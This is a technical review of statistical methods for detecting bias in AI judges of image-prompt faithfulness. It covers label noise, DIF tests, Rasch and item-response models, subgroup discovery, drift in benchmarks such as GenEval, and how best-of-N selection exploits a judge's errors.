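All of these methods assume that images at the same level really are equally faithful. When labels contain errors, an unbiased judge can appear biased, and collecting more images makes the false result more convincing.

Suppose that 80% of colour images and 40% of counting images are truly faithful. The annotator labels 90% of images correctly in both types, and the judge is also right on 90% of both faithful and unfaithful images, whatever their type. The mistakes of the annotator and the judge are independent. For 100 images of each type, the expected results are:

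| | Label | Images | Truly faithful | Passed by the judge | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | Faithful | 74 | 72 | 65 | 88% |
| Counting | Faithful | 42 | 36 | 33 | 79% |
| Colour | Unfaithful | 26 | 8 | 9 | 35% |
| Counting | Unfaithful | 58 | 4 | 9 | 16% |

The judge passes 88% of the colour images labelled faithful but only 79% of the counting ones. This happens because 6 of the 42 counting images labelled faithful are really unfaithful, compared with 2 of the 74 colour images. The judge correctly fails most of these mislabelled images, which makes it look strict on counting. Delta is −2.0, which is classed as a "large" effect even though the judge has no bias.

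The false DIF always makes the judge look strict on the type of prompt that the generator performs worse on. Label errors can therefore make a judge appear biased when the generator is actually weaker on that type, and the test should distinguish these two cases.

Simulations of ordinary tests show a milder version of the problem. *Reliability-Targeted Simulation of Item Response Data* (2025) simulated tests of 20 questions with 500 people in each group. None of the questions had DIF, but when the groups differed in average ability by half a standard deviation, significance tests flagged about 10 to 15% of the questions instead of the intended 5%.

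Label errors can also look like crossing DIF. If 80% of images are faithful for both prompt types, but annotators mislabel 2% of colour images and 10% of counting images, an unbiased judge can seem to treat the two types differently. In this example, it looks slightly strict on counting images labelled faithful, passing 88% compared with 90% for colour. It looks lenient on counting images labelled unfaithful, passing 35% compared with 16% for colour. It is impossible to tell from these pass rates alone that annotation errors caused the reversal.

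Besides making careless mistakes, people can share a bias. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* reports that predictors using only the surface form of texts could reproduce 67.4% of the human votes in MT-Bench, a collection of comparisons between chatbot answers. If annotators tend to accept an attractive picture with one bird too many, a judge that counts correctly will look strict on counting. A DIF test can show that a judge and people differ in how they treat prompt types, but not which of them is right.

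### More accurate matching

The simplest remedy is to take the majority label of several annotators. The table repeats the 80% and 40% example under the assumption that annotators make independent mistakes.

| Annotators per image | Correct majority labels | Delta for the unbiased judge |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90.0% | −2.0 |
| 3 | 97.2% | −0.9 |
| 5 | 99.1% | −0.3 |

Three annotators are barely enough to reduce the false effect from large to negligible. The improvement is smaller if annotators tend to make the same mistakes, such as overlooking a bird hidden in a tree. Adding annotators also doesn't help with unclear instructions, because everyone may misread them in the same way.

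Another remedy is to choose images so that each prompt type has a similar share of truly faithful ones, for instance by adding colour images from a weaker generator. If these shares and the annotators' error rates are equal across types, the false DIF disappears, because images with the same label are equally likely to be mislabelled whatever their type. This has to be done before labelling, because discarding labelled images to balance the types doesn't change the proportion of mistakes among the images with each label.

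An evaluator who knows the annotators' error rate can also correct for it. Let *x* be the number of truly faithful colour images that the judge passes and *y* the number of truly unfaithful ones. With 90% accurate labels, the 65 passes among images labelled faithful and the 9 among the rest give two equations:

0.9*x* + 0.1*y* = 65

0.1*x* + 0.9*y* = 9

The solution is *x* = 72 and *y* = 2. The number of truly faithful colour images, *n*, satisfies 0.9*n* + 0.1(100 − *n*) = 74, so *n* = 80. The judge's corrected pass rate on faithful colour images is therefore 72 / 80 = 90%. The same calculation for counting gives 36 / 40, also 90%, so the apparent bias disappears.

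The evaluator can estimate the annotators' error rate from their disagreements, and should do so separately for each prompt type. If two annotators are each wrong on 10% of images and make independent mistakes, they disagree on 2 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 18% of them. The correction also assumes that the annotators and the judge don't fail on the same images. If both miss a half-hidden sixth bird, the judge will look more accurate than it is.

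Latent-variable models treat true faithfulness as an unknown quantity, use each annotator's answer as an imperfect sign of it, and estimate the error rates and the DIF together. They need anchor items to place the groups on one scale. *Differential Item Functioning* (2026) explains that analysts usually fix the average and spread of the reference group and require the anchor items to work the same way in every group. For images, an anchor could be an annotator or a checklist question that is equally accurate for counting and colour prompts. *DIF Statistical Inference without Knowing Anchoring Items* (2021) offers a method that doesn't require choosing the anchors in advance.

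These models need a lot of data. *Identifying Causes of Test Unfairness* (2026) simulated tests with 60 anchor items and detected one constant form of DIF 47% of the time with a sample of 1,000 and 97% of the time with 4,000. With 30 anchors, the results were further from those based on true ability, though most detection rates still differed by less than four percentage points. An image with three human labels has far fewer anchors, so the two-equation correction may be more practical for a small study.

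### Choosing what to match on

In educational testing, biased questions can distort the total score used to match test-takers. The usual remedy, called purification, is to test every question, remove those that show DIF, recompute the scores and repeat until the set of questions stops changing. Human checklists can be purified the same way. If annotators' answers to "Is the steeple missing?" are inconsistent with their answers to the other questions about the same image, removing that question gives a cleaner measure of faithfulness.

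An evaluator can also purify the matching set by keeping only images whose labels are unusually certain, such as those on which three annotators agree. In the earlier example, this would retain 73% of images and leave about 0.1% of their labels wrong. But these images are probably easier than average, so the judge may be fair on them and biased on the rest. The evaluator should compare the results with and without the disputed images.

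Matching images on the average score of several judges, instead of on human labels, fails when the judges share a bias. Suppose most of them pass counting images too easily. A counting image would then be less faithful than a colour image with the same average. A judge with the common bias would show no DIF, while an unbiased judge would look strict on counting. Leaving the tested judge out of the average (a "rest score" in psychometrics) does not remove the bias the others share.

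The matching variable also has to measure the right property. Stewart and colleagues first matched language models from OpenAI and Anthropic on their overall refusal scores and flagged 13 HarmBench requests as favouring one developer's models. When they matched the models separately within direct requests, requests embedded in a longer scenario, and requests for copyrighted text, only one flag remained.

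One explanation is that the overall score mixed different abilities. A model might refuse dangerous requests reliably but reproduce song lyrics, so two models with the same total could behave differently on each type of request. Stewart and colleagues caution that separate matching may also hide real differences between developers, because it uses scores from the requests being tested. The comparison included only 21 OpenAI models and 11 Anthropic models.

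Prompts that mix demands raise the same choice. Two images of "four white bicycles in front of three plastic cows" can each get six of seven elements right, one with a wrong count and the other with a wrong colour. Matching them on the overall fraction correct treats them as equally faithful. Comparing a judge's answers about the count with human labels for the count is a better test of its counting. Testing the judge's total score still requires an overall human rating, and running both analyses shows how much the result depends on the choice.

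### Precedents in essay scoring

Automated essay scoring has the same basic structure, since a model grades essays that people have already graded. *Investigating first-language bias in LLM-based automated essay scoring* (Gayed, 2026) fine-tuned the language model Gemma-3-27B on 480 essays and tested it on 12,100 TOEFL essays by speakers of 11 languages. Human raters had placed the TOEFL essays in a low, medium or high band, and Gayed compared the model's scores, from 0 to 5, for essays in the same band.

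| Human band | Average score of European-language writers minus East-Asian-language writers |
|---|---|
| Low | +0.21 |
| Medium | +0.33 |
| High | +0.30 |

The languages also had nearly the same order in all three bands, so the shift resembles uniform DIF. A steady shift also explains why the accuracy gap reversed between bands. The model put 92% of Japanese speakers' medium essays and 64% of German speakers' medium essays in the right band, but for high essays the figures were 52% and 86%. Higher scores push some of the German speakers' medium essays into the high band, while lower scores pull some of the Japanese speakers' high essays out of it. An evaluator who compares only accuracy across prompt types could likewise mistake a steady shift for something more complicated.

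It is unclear whether the shift is a bias, because the bands are wide. The medium band covers human scores from 2.5 to 3.5. The high band held 61% of German speakers' essays and 17% of Japanese speakers', so German speakers' medium essays may also be closer to the top of their band. If they were better than Japanese speakers' medium essays by a third of a point on average, that difference would explain the whole gap. Sorting images into three broad levels of faithfulness can create the same problem, so narrower levels or the original ratings are better when there are enough images.

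Hao, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Coding of Communication Data Using ChatGPT*, describe a broader set of checks that Williamson and colleagues proposed for automated scoring in 2012. These compare four things across groups:

- the difference between average human and automated scores
- the association between human and automated scores
- the reliability of the automated scores
- how well the automated scores predict a second human rating or another outcome.

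Hao and colleagues adapted the last three to test how ChatGPT classified 8,479 chat messages from teams working on shared tasks. They found that ChatGPT was as consistent as human raters across gender and racial groups. They also stress that consistency with human scores is not the same as fairness in the psychometric sense, which requires scores to mean the same thing for every group.

### Rasch models and strict judges

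The methods so far test one judge and one pair of groups at a time. A many-facet Rasch model can handle several judges and groups together by giving each its own term. For judges that pass or fail images, such a model could be

ln[*p* / (1 − *p*)] = *θ*ₙ − *α*ⱼ − *β*ⱼₜ

Here *θ*ₙ is the faithfulness of image *n*, *α*ⱼ is how strict judge *j* is overall, and *β*ⱼₜ is how much stricter it is on prompt type *t*. The judge that is lenient on counting would have a *β* of about −1.08 for counting compared with colours, which is the natural log of the Mantel-Haenszel odds ratio, 0.34.

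Sachdeva and Boudol applied this approach in August 2026 to nine language models that rated hate speech, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The comments came from a corpus that 11,143 people had rated on ten questions, such as whether a comment insults or dehumanises its target. They fixed each comment's hatefulness and each question's difficulty at the values estimated from the human ratings. This corresponds to matching images on human-rated faithfulness.

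All nine models called comments hateful more readily than the median human rater did. But the size of the gap varied by question, and 30 of the 90 combinations of model and question differed significantly from the model's overall strictness. When asked whether a comment was hate speech, every model said yes more readily than its overall strictness predicted. On questions about dehumanisation, violence and genocide, the models generally needed more evidence than predicted. A single strictness figure for each model would have hidden these opposite tendencies.

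Sachdeva and Boudol then tested for differential rater functioning, which is DIF in a rater's strictness. They added a term for the group that each comment targeted and used 5,990 comments about 14 groups. The differences in strictness were significant for 82 of the 126 combinations of model and group. All nine models rated comments about Muslims as more hateful than expected, and they generally rated comments about gay people as less hateful than expected. Replacing the targeted group with the prompt type would turn this into a test of an image judge.

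The results need the same caution as a DIF test. With thousands of comments, even small differences can be statistically significant. The human ratings could also vary with the targeted group, in which case some of the apparent bias would come from the human raters. Sachdeva and Boudol don't classify these effects by size, but converting the odds ratios to the ETS scale gives a rough guide. When they reversed the order of the questions, four models became significantly stricter, with odds ratios from 1.31 to 1.84. These correspond to absolute deltas of about 0.6 to 1.4, which range from negligible to moderate.

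The prompt-type term in a Rasch model is a constant shift, so it would fail to detect the inverted judge, just as the Mantel-Haenszel ratio does. The inversion would appear instead as a large gap between the judge's verdicts and the model's predictions. An evaluator who reports the shift but not how well the model fits could conclude that the judge treats negation fairly.

### Item-response studies of model judges

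Item response theory is the wider family of models that relate answers to an unobserved property, and several 2026 studies apply it to model judges. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (Choi, Park and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing an image judge. It examines seven models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, on text and images. For images, it uses VIEScore, in which the model writes its grades, on one image-generation task and two image-editing tasks.

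They made small changes to the judge's instructions, such as typos, extra line breaks and synonyms, and measured how much the changes affected the link between grades and estimated quality. On their index, where 0.10 or less is acceptable, the text judges mostly stayed below 0.30, while VIEScore ranged from 0.16 to 1.32. With fixed instructions, VIEScore was highly consistent, with at least 80% of the variation in its quality estimates reflecting differences between images rather than uncertainty in the estimates.

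Despite this consistency, the correlation between the models' ratings and human ratings was close to zero on the image tasks, compared with 0.2 to 0.5 on text. Choi and colleagues call this a "validity gap", meaning that the judges may consistently measure something other than what people measure. The models they used are no longer current, so the figures may not hold for newer judges.

Their method also can't reveal DIF between prompt types. It estimates each image's quality from the judge's grades under four nearly identical instructions. A judge that gives counting images an extra point would do so under all four, which would raise the model's estimates of those images' quality. Only an outside reference, such as human labels, can separate the judge's leniency from real quality.

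In *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment*, Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026) did use separate human ratings. Eight people and 17 small open-weight language models rated 1,600 summaries for coherence, consistency with the source, fluency and relevance. The researchers fitted one Rasch model to the human ratings and another to the language models' ratings, then measured how far the ratings of each summary were from what the Rasch model predicted. Large gaps marked the cases that were hard to judge.

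| Comparison between people and models | Correlation of quality estimates | Correlation of difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| All eight people and all 17 models | 0.37 | 0.09 |
| Three experts and the seven largest models | 0.69 | 0.09 |

The experts and the larger models agreed fairly well on which summaries were good, but hardly at all on which judgments were hard. Some of the disagreement about difficulty could be noise, since an estimate based on three experts is imprecise. Noise is a less likely explanation for the differences between the four qualities. For consistency, 75% of the judgments were hard for models, compared with 51% for people, while for coherence the figures were 35% and 57%.

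Checking a summary for consistency with its source involves comparing many details, as does checking an image against a long prompt, so the same analysis would suit image judges. An evaluator could fit the model to several judges and annotators, then compare the average size of the prediction errors for each prompt type. The evaluator could then identify the inverted judge by its large errors on negation, even though its average strictness looks normal.

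## Finding failing subgroups that nobody has labelled

A judge can pass a DIF test on counting prompts and still fail badly on one kind of counting image, such as pictures of more than five overlapping objects, because the test averages over all the images in each group it compares. Two families of methods search for such subgroups. Recursive partitioning splits the labelled images by recorded features, such as the number of objects requested. Slice discovery needs no recorded features, because it clusters images by their content and by how the judge's verdicts compare with people's.

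### Splitting the data with a tree

Strobl, Kopf and Zeileis brought recursive partitioning to DIF testing in 2015 with Rasch trees. *Examining Exams Using Rasch Models and Assessment of Measurement Invariance* (Zeileis, 2024) applies them to a 13-question mathematics exam that 729 students took in two sessions. The method fits a Rasch model and tests whether question difficulty changes with any recorded feature of the students. It then splits the students at the strongest change and repeats the test within each group.

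The tree first split the students by session, then split each session into weaker and stronger students at cut-offs derived from the data. One question was much harder for the second session, although its two versions posed nearly the same problem. The first session's version used a story from the previous semester's exam, which students may have practised.

A Rasch tree for image judges would estimate faithfulness from the judges' own verdicts, which fails when they share a bias. With human labels, an evaluator can use a logistic regression tree instead. Berger and Tutz (2015), in *Detection of Uniform and Non-Uniform Differential Item Functioning by Item Focussed Trees*, developed one for test questions. Applied to a judge, it works as follows:

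1. Fit ln[*p* / (1 − *p*)] = *a* + *b* · *f* to all the images. Here *p* is the probability that the judge passes an image, and *f* is 1 if people call the image faithful and 0 if they don't.
2. For every feature and every possible cut point, refit the regression with a different *a*, *b* or both on each side of the cut. Keep the split that improves the fit most.
3. Shuffle that feature's values among the images 1,000 times and find the best cut each time. With *m* features, accept the split only if fewer than 0.05/*m* of the shuffled versions fit as well as the real one.
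4. Repeat within each part until no split passes the test or the parts become too small. Zeileis required at least 50 people in each.

The shuffling matters because the best of many cut points always looks better than a typical one. In simulations with three features and no DIF, Berger and Tutz's method wrongly flagged only about 2% of questions.

The invented example below has 600 counting images, and half the images in every row are faithful. The evaluator recorded the requested number, whether objects overlap, the picture's style and the prompt's length.

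| Part of the tree | Images | Faithful images passed | Unfaithful images passed | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All counting images | 600 | 85% | 15% | 85% |
| Up to five objects | 400 | 92% | 8% | 92% |
| More than five objects | 200 | 71% | 29% | 71% |
| More than five, none overlapping | 120 | 85% | 15% | 85% |
| More than five, some overlapping | 80 | 50% | 50% | 50% |

The judge does no better than chance on crowded images with overlapping objects, even though its overall agreement is 85%. The same procedure could split prompts first by whether they contain a negation and then by whether they name a colour, and so find a failure on prompts that do both.

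This tree finds differences between the rows only because it lets *b* change. The judge passes half the images in every row, so a tree that let only *a* change would find none. The value of *b*, the gap in log odds of passing between faithful and unfaithful images, falls from 4.9 for up to five objects to zero for overlapping objects.

Trees can also split too often. Henninger, Debelak and Strobl (2022), in *A New Stopping Criterion for Rasch Trees*, fitted trees to answers from a general knowledge quiz and found two subgroups in a sample of 500 people but seven in a sample of 5,000. To avoid splits on trivial differences, they proposed accepting a split only if at least one question shows moderate DIF on the ETS scale. This rule uses the Mantel-Haenszel ratio, so it would reject the splits in the example, where errors in opposite directions cancel out. For a judge, it would be better to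 require a minimum drop in agreement, such as ten percentage points.

A tree cannot split on a feature that nobody recorded. It can also miss a combination of features that have no effect separately. Suppose a judge fails on overlapping objects in photographs and on separate objects in drawings. If the four combinations are equally common, neither overlap nor style changes the agreement by itself, so the tree never makes the first split. Testing pairs of features directly would find the problem, but would require many more comparisons.

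### Clustering the disagreements

Slice discovery starts from the images themselves and looks for subsets of the data, called slices, whose members have something in common and on which a model does unusually badly. *Domino* (Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues, 2022) does this in three steps. An evaluator could adapt them to a judge by treating the human label as the correct answer and the judge's verdict as the prediction.

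1. Embed each case, for example by joining the CLIP vectors of the prompt and the image.
2. Cluster the cases with a mixture model, which gives each case a probability of belonging to each cluster.
3. Average the vectors in each cluster, subtract the average for the cluster's most common label, and find the closest match in a large list of phrases.

In the second step, the probability that a case belongs to cluster *j* is proportional to

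P(*j*) × P(vector | *j*) × [P(human label | *j*) × P(judge's verdict | *j*)]^*γ*

The first two factors alone would group cases with similar content. The factor in brackets favours clusters with one kind of error, such as unfaithful images that the judge passed, and a larger *γ* gives that factor more weight.

Eyuboglu and colleagues tested Domino in 1,235 settings where they already knew which slices were weak. It found 36% of these slices, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods. They warn that such a tool could create a false sense of security, because a model may be failing on slices the tool missed.

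A slice can also be misleading. In *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023) showed 15 people slices from two algorithms and asked them to describe where an object detection model failed. They then collected more images that matched each description. They counted a description as correct if the model's accuracy on those images was at least 20 percentage points below its overall accuracy on that object.

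| Images that people saw | Correct descriptions |
|---|---|
| Slices from Domino | 73% |
| Slices from PlaneSpot | 49% |
| Random errors | 35% |

Only Domino's advantage over random errors was statistically significant. When at least 15 of the 20 images in a slice matched a description, the description was correct 60% of the time, about the same as for all the slices, so tidy slices were no more trustworthy than untidy ones. Johnson and colleagues suggest that the algorithms pick out the errors within a group and leave out the cases the model gets right. A cluster of misjudged bicycles, for example, does not show that the judge is bad at bicycles. *What Is Wrong with My Model?* (2024) explains that *semantic data slicing* addresses this by collecting all the cases that fit a description, so that the evaluator can test the whole group.

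### Why negated prompts do not form a cluster

Clustering can separate only prompts whose embeddings differ, and CLIP gives a caption and its negation nearly the same embedding. "A kitchen with no people" is therefore likely to end up near "a kitchen with people" and far from "a beach with no dogs".

Suppose a kitchen cluster contains 30 ordinary prompts, three of which the judge gets wrong, and 10 negated prompts, six of which it gets wrong. The error rate is 60% on the negated prompts but only 22.5% across the cluster. Beach and street clusters would have similar error rates, so none would stand out. A larger *γ* could group the errors together, but the group would also include the mistakes on ordinary prompts. The description step would still fail, because the vectors it compares are almost identical for "people" and "no people".

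CLIP retains some information about negation. In *When Negation Is a Geometry Problem in Vision-Language Models*, Sammani, Chamiti and colleagues (2026) trained a linear classifier to tell captions from their negated versions. At the fourth layer of the text encoder, it was at least 99% accurate for all three CLIP models they tested. But a classifier can rely on a single direction in the vectors, while clustering depends on the overall distance between them, which mostly reflects content. *Not Just What's There* (2026) shows the same pattern in a plot of CLIP's text vectors. Different pairs of sentences were well separated, but the affirmative and negative sentences within each pair stayed close together.

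Fine-tuning CLIP on negation does not necessarily help. Alhamoud and colleagues plotted the caption vectors of ConCLIP, a version trained for this purpose. It separated negated captions from affirmative ones but put "no dog" and "no cat" in almost the same place. A text-only sentence encoder separated captions by both object and negation, so it is a better choice for clustering prompts. An even simpler option is to search the prompts for words such as "no" and "without" and give the result to a decision tree as a feature. CLIP also gives neighbouring numbers very similar vectors, which causes a similar problem for counts.

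A language model can find such patterns by reading the failures instead of measuring distances between vectors. *Mass-Producing Failures of Multimodal Systems with Language Models* (2023) describes a system that collected individual CLIP failures and used language models to group them into 14 general types, including negation. Without the individual examples, the language models named only 2 of the 14, so most of the types came from the data rather than from what the models already knew.

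### False discoveries and the smallest useful subgroup

Ten yes/no features form 45 pairs, and each pair divides the images into four subgroups, making 180 subgroups to compare. At the usual 5% significance level, about nine would look different by chance even if the judge were equally good on all of them. The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of tests, so a subgroup would need a p-value below 0.05/180, or about 0.0003, to count as different.

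The worst subgroup in a search also tends to look worse than it is. If a judge agrees with people on 85% of images in every subgroup, and an evaluator checks 50 separate subgroups of 40 images each, the lowest measured agreement will be about 71% on average. Reporting the lowest figure as the judge's accuracy on that subgroup would be wrong even if the judge really were less accurate there.

The remedy is to confirm the finding on new data. The evaluator writes down the exact rule for the subgroup, such as "more than five objects requested, at least two overlapping", and collects new prompts and images that fit it, whether or not the judge gets them right. People then label them, and the evaluator runs a single test. Holding back part of the original data also works if all the images from each prompt are kept together, but if the subgroup is rare, the held-back part may contain too few of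 its images to test.

Suppose the judge agrees with people on 58 of 100 new images with crowded, overlapping objects. The 95% interval for its agreement rate is about 48% to 68%. This is enough to confirm that the judge does much worse on these images than its overall 85%, but not enough to tell whether it is at chance.

The next table shows how many independent images a subgroup needs for an 80% chance of detecting that its agreement is below 85%. The last column applies the Bonferroni correction for 180 subgroups.

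| True agreement in the subgroup | One subgroup, chosen in advance | One of 180 subgroups |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 11 | 25 |
| 70% | 53 | 126 |
| 75% | 114 | 277 |

With 600 labelled images, a subgroup that makes up 5% of the data has only 30 images. A search could find that subgroup if the judge matched its labels no more often than chance, but would probably miss it if the judge matched them 70% of the time. Estimating the judge's pass rates for faithful and unfaithful images separately requires more labelled images.

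New data do not help if people mislabel them in the same way, for instance by miscounting overlapping objects. Land and Bikel (2026) looked for wrong labels in seven text benchmarks in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* by finding questions on which stronger models were less likely to match the official answer. Of the 200 most suspicious labels, 95% were wrong according to a consensus of strong models. Many of the errors came from mechanical labelling rules or older datasets, so they could easily be concentrated in one subgroup. Having several annotators recheck the disagreements and a sample of the agreements guards against such errors.

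### Searches on reward models and model judges

In 2025 and 2026, several teams published searches for unknown biases, mostly in models that judge text. No one appears to have published a tree or slice-discovery study of an image-faithfulness judge.

The preference for longer answers is among the best-replicated findings. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) measured it, along with sycophancy and overconfidence, in five strong reward models. Earlier work had reported all three biases, but they also found new ones towards the styles of particular models and the order of the answers.

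*UNMASK* (2026) found the length pattern without searching for it specifically. It searched six subsets of RewardBench 2, a benchmark of human preferences, for surface features that predict the preferred answer. In the safety subset, apologetic refusals predicted the preferred answer with an odds ratio of 161. The search did not involve a reward model, so this result describes the benchmark's labels, not how any particular model scores answers. In the subset on following precise instructions, the search kept none of its 95 candidate features. The paper notes that there may be no surface pattern in that subset, or that the search may have been unable to express it.

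*RewardExplainer* (2026) started from 50 pairs of answers scored by one reward model and identified six possible biases, including preferences for redundant detail and prestigious-sounding language. Training on data built from these findings improved three reward models on two tests of bias. This suggests the findings are useful beyond the first model, but does not show that all six biases occur in the other two.

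Other systems have a language model suggest the candidates. In *BiasScope* (2026), a teacher model analyses a judge's errors and explanations, merges similar biases and removes those already known. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) takes more care to avoid false discoveries, testing each suggested bias on progressively larger samples, using altered versions of the same input, and correcting for the number of tests. Across seven language models making decisions about hiring, loans and university admissions, it found new biases, such as one related to Spanish fluency, and confirmed known ones related to gender and race. The same design would suit an image judge, with edited images as the altered inputs.

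These searches are not exhaustive either. *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself* (2025) uses a reward model's scores to generate answers that the model scores wrongly. Letting the generator choose from more words exposed more failures but made the text less readable, so the researchers accepted incomplete coverage.

Cong and colleagues tried a cheaper approach. They trained a simple classifier to predict which summaries would be easy for people to rate but hard for language models. Its AUROC was 0.63, only modestly better than guessing. When summaries were rated for consistency with the source, the number of digits and the number of negations were among the most influential features. The result comes from a single benchmark and has not yet been replicated, but a similar classifier could help evaluators of image judges decide which images to label next.

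## How new image generators and optimisation weaken a judge

A judge that passes its check on one set of images may not pass on another. New generators produce images in new styles and with fewer mistakes. Using the judge's scores to select outputs or train a generator also changes the images, because both uses favour images that the judge overrates.

### A saturated benchmark that looked unsolved

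Kamath and colleagues audited GenEval in December 2025, about two years after its release. Three annotators judged each image by majority vote, and all three agreed on 85.1% of images. The last column of the table shows what a hypothetical judge would report if it always passed 80% of faithful images and 19% of unfaithful ones, and is not from the audit.

| Generator | GenEval | People | People minus GenEval | Judge with fixed error rates |
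|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 44.8% | 42.5% | −2.4 | 44.9% |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 53.5% | 56.6% | 3.1 | 53.5% |
| Stable Diffusion 3 Medium | 69.8% | 75.2% | 5.4 | 64.9% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 69.6% | 77.0% | 7.4 | 66.0% |
| FLUX.1-dev | 62.9% | 73.1% | 10.1 | 63.6% |
| Bagel | 78.8% | 87.7% | 8.9 | 72.5% |
| Qwen-Image | 81.4% | 92.4% | 11.0 | 75.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | 75.4% | 93.1% | 17.7 | 75.8% |

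Many generators do better when a language model first expands the prompt into a detailed description. With expanded prompts, people judged 94.8 to 96.7% of images from the last four generators in the table correct, which left little room for improvement on the benchmark. GenEval scored the same generators at 79.6 to 87.2%, which suggested much more room. It also ranked Gemini, which people rated highest, just below Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large. Papers often report gains of two or three points on GenEval, which are much smaller than the gaps between its scores and the human ratings.

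Some of the errors come from GenEval's object detector. Dining tables in its training photographs usually have chairs or people around them, and the detector labelled a dining table drawn by Bagel as a bench. It labelled a toothbrush above a bus as a bird.

The widening gap does not prove that the detector has become less accurate, though. If a share *h* of images is faithful, and the judge passes a share *s* of the faithful images and *q* of the unfaithful ones, then

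judge's score = *s* · *h* + *q* · (1 − *h*)

For Stable Diffusion 2.1, the wrongly passed and wrongly failed images nearly cancel out. Gemini makes so few unfaithful images that almost no wrongly passed images offset the wrongly failed ones, so the gap between the judge's score and people's grows to 17 points even though the judge hasn't changed. The hypothetical judge's scores are within a point of GenEval's for four generators and about four to six points lower for the other four. Image-by-image agreement with people would better show whether GenEval got worse, because for the hypothetical judge it stays at about 80% for every generator.

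Whatever the cause, close averages on an old generator are poor evidence that a judge is accurate. The hypothetical judge also shrinks every difference, including those between prompt types, to 61% of its true size (0.80 − 0.19), so a 40-point gap between colours and counts would look like 24 points.

### Wrongly failed images by prompt type

The GPT-5.5 audit in *EPIC* (May 2026) breaks down GenEval's failures by prompt type. The last column below is calculated by assuming that GPT-5.5 was right and that every image GenEval passed was faithful.

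| Prompt type | Images GenEval failed | Faithful according to GPT-5.5 | GenEval's failure rate | Implied failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour binding | 90 | 75 | 22.5% | 3.8% |
| One colour | 41 | 29 | 10.9% | 3.2% |
| Counting | 41 | 35 | 12.8% | 1.9% |
| Position | 36 | 32 | 9.0% | 1.0% |
| Two objects | 16 | 16 | 4.0% | 0% |
| One object | 3 | 3 | 0.9% | 0% |

GenEval's failure rate is 13.5 points higher on colour binding than on position. The difference is less than three points in the last column, so most of the apparent weakness on binding may come from the judge.

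If GPT-5.5 accepted images too easily, these figures exaggerate GenEval's mistakes. The audit also covered only images that GenEval had failed, so the implied failure rates leave out any unfaithful images that GenEval passed. EPIC's own checker had influenced which images EPIC kept, so they are not typical generator output.

### Newer generators and question-based judges

Replacing the object detector with a vision-language model does not solve the problem permanently. Kamath and colleagues ran VQAScore and Soft-TIFA on three backbones, Qwen2-VL (August 2024), Qwen2.5-VL (January 2025) and Qwen3-VL (September 2025), and compared the scores with human labels on GenEval 2. For each backbone, VQAScore's AUROC was high on generators older than the backbone and fell further the newer the generator was, while Soft-TIFA's AUROC fell less. They suggest that a change in image style may affect Soft-TIFA's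 short questions about single elements less than VQAScore's one question about the whole prompt.

The pooled results show a similar difference. In the columns marked "expanded", the generator received the expanded prompt but the judge still used the original. Soft-TIFA refers to the geometric-mean version.

| Backbone | VQAScore, original | VQAScore, expanded | Soft-TIFA, original | Soft-TIFA, expanded |
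|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL | 89.1% | 83.7% | 93.1% | 92.5% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 89.8% | 85.2% | 92.9% | 92.6% |
| Qwen3-VL | 93.5% | 90.5% | 94.2% | 94.4% |
| GPT-4o | 92.1% | 89.6% | 91.7% | 88.8% |

With the Qwen backbones, VQAScore loses 3 to 5 points on expanded prompts, while Soft-TIFA loses almost none. Both lose about 3 points with GPT-4o, so splitting the prompt into questions does not guarantee stability.

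VQAScore may have declined partly because the test became harder. Stable Diffusion 2.1 got only 2.5% of GenEval 2 prompts entirely right, and all of those prompts had three or four atoms. A score that fell with prompt length would separate those few successes from the failures quite well. It would do worse on newer generators, which also succeed on longer prompts. A harder test does not explain why the decline starts later for newer backbones, so that later start is the better evidence of drift. Qwen3-VL came out after all eight generators, so its high figures may not hold for the generators of 2026.

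Soft-TIFA's clearest failure is on verbs, which in GenEval 2 are "chasing", "playing with" and "jumping over". It gave the four most recent generators an average of 31.4% on verbs, while people gave them 65.0%. People gave the same generators about 54% on spatial relations, so verbs were not the generators' weakest skill. EPIC reports Soft-TIFA scores of 51.1% on verbs and 73.8% on positions for the newer FLUX.2-dev. Without human labels, nobody can tell how much of that gap comes from the generator.

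EPIC's own checker has a similar weakness. It accepted only 36.7% of the action requirements that GPT-5.6 Sol marked as satisfied, compared with 76.1% of the exact-count requirements.

### How best-of-N selection favours the judge's errors

In best-of-*N* selection, a system generates *N* images for a prompt and keeps the one the judge scores highest. An image can score highest because it is the most faithful or because the judge overrates it, so the selected image is more likely to be overrated than a randomly chosen one, even if the judge's errors are pure noise.

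Suppose that faithfulness varies between images from one prompt with standard deviation *σ*_f, and the judge adds an independent error with standard deviation *σ*ₑ. If both follow a normal distribution, the selected image exceeds the average image by

gain in score = *m* × √(*σ*_f² + *σ*ₑ²)

gain in faithfulness = *m* × *σ*_f² / √(*σ*_f² + *σ*ₑ²)

Here *m* is the expected highest value among *N* draws from a standard normal distribution, about 1.77 for 16 images. Suppose *σ*_f is 1 for both colours and counts, and *σ*ₑ is 0.5 for colours and 1 for counts. On colours, the score rises by 1.97 and faithfulness by 1.58. On counts, where the judge is noisier, the score rises more, by 2.50, but faithfulness rises less, by 1.25.

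Random noise in a judge's scores makes selection less useful, but systematic errors can make it harmful. In the next invented example, half of all images are faithful, and the judge gives them 0.90. It gives 0.10 to all unfaithful colour images and most unfaithful counting images. But 10% of counting images show one overlapping object too many, and the judge gives these 0.95. With a cut-off of 0.5, the judge agrees with people on every randomly chosen colour image and on 90% of randomly chosen counting images.

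| Images per prompt | Colours: score | Colours: faithful | Counts: score | Counts: faithful | Both: score | Both: faithful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 50% | 0.59 | 50% | 0.54 | 50% |
| 4 | 0.85 | 94% | 0.90 | 63% | 0.87 | 78% |
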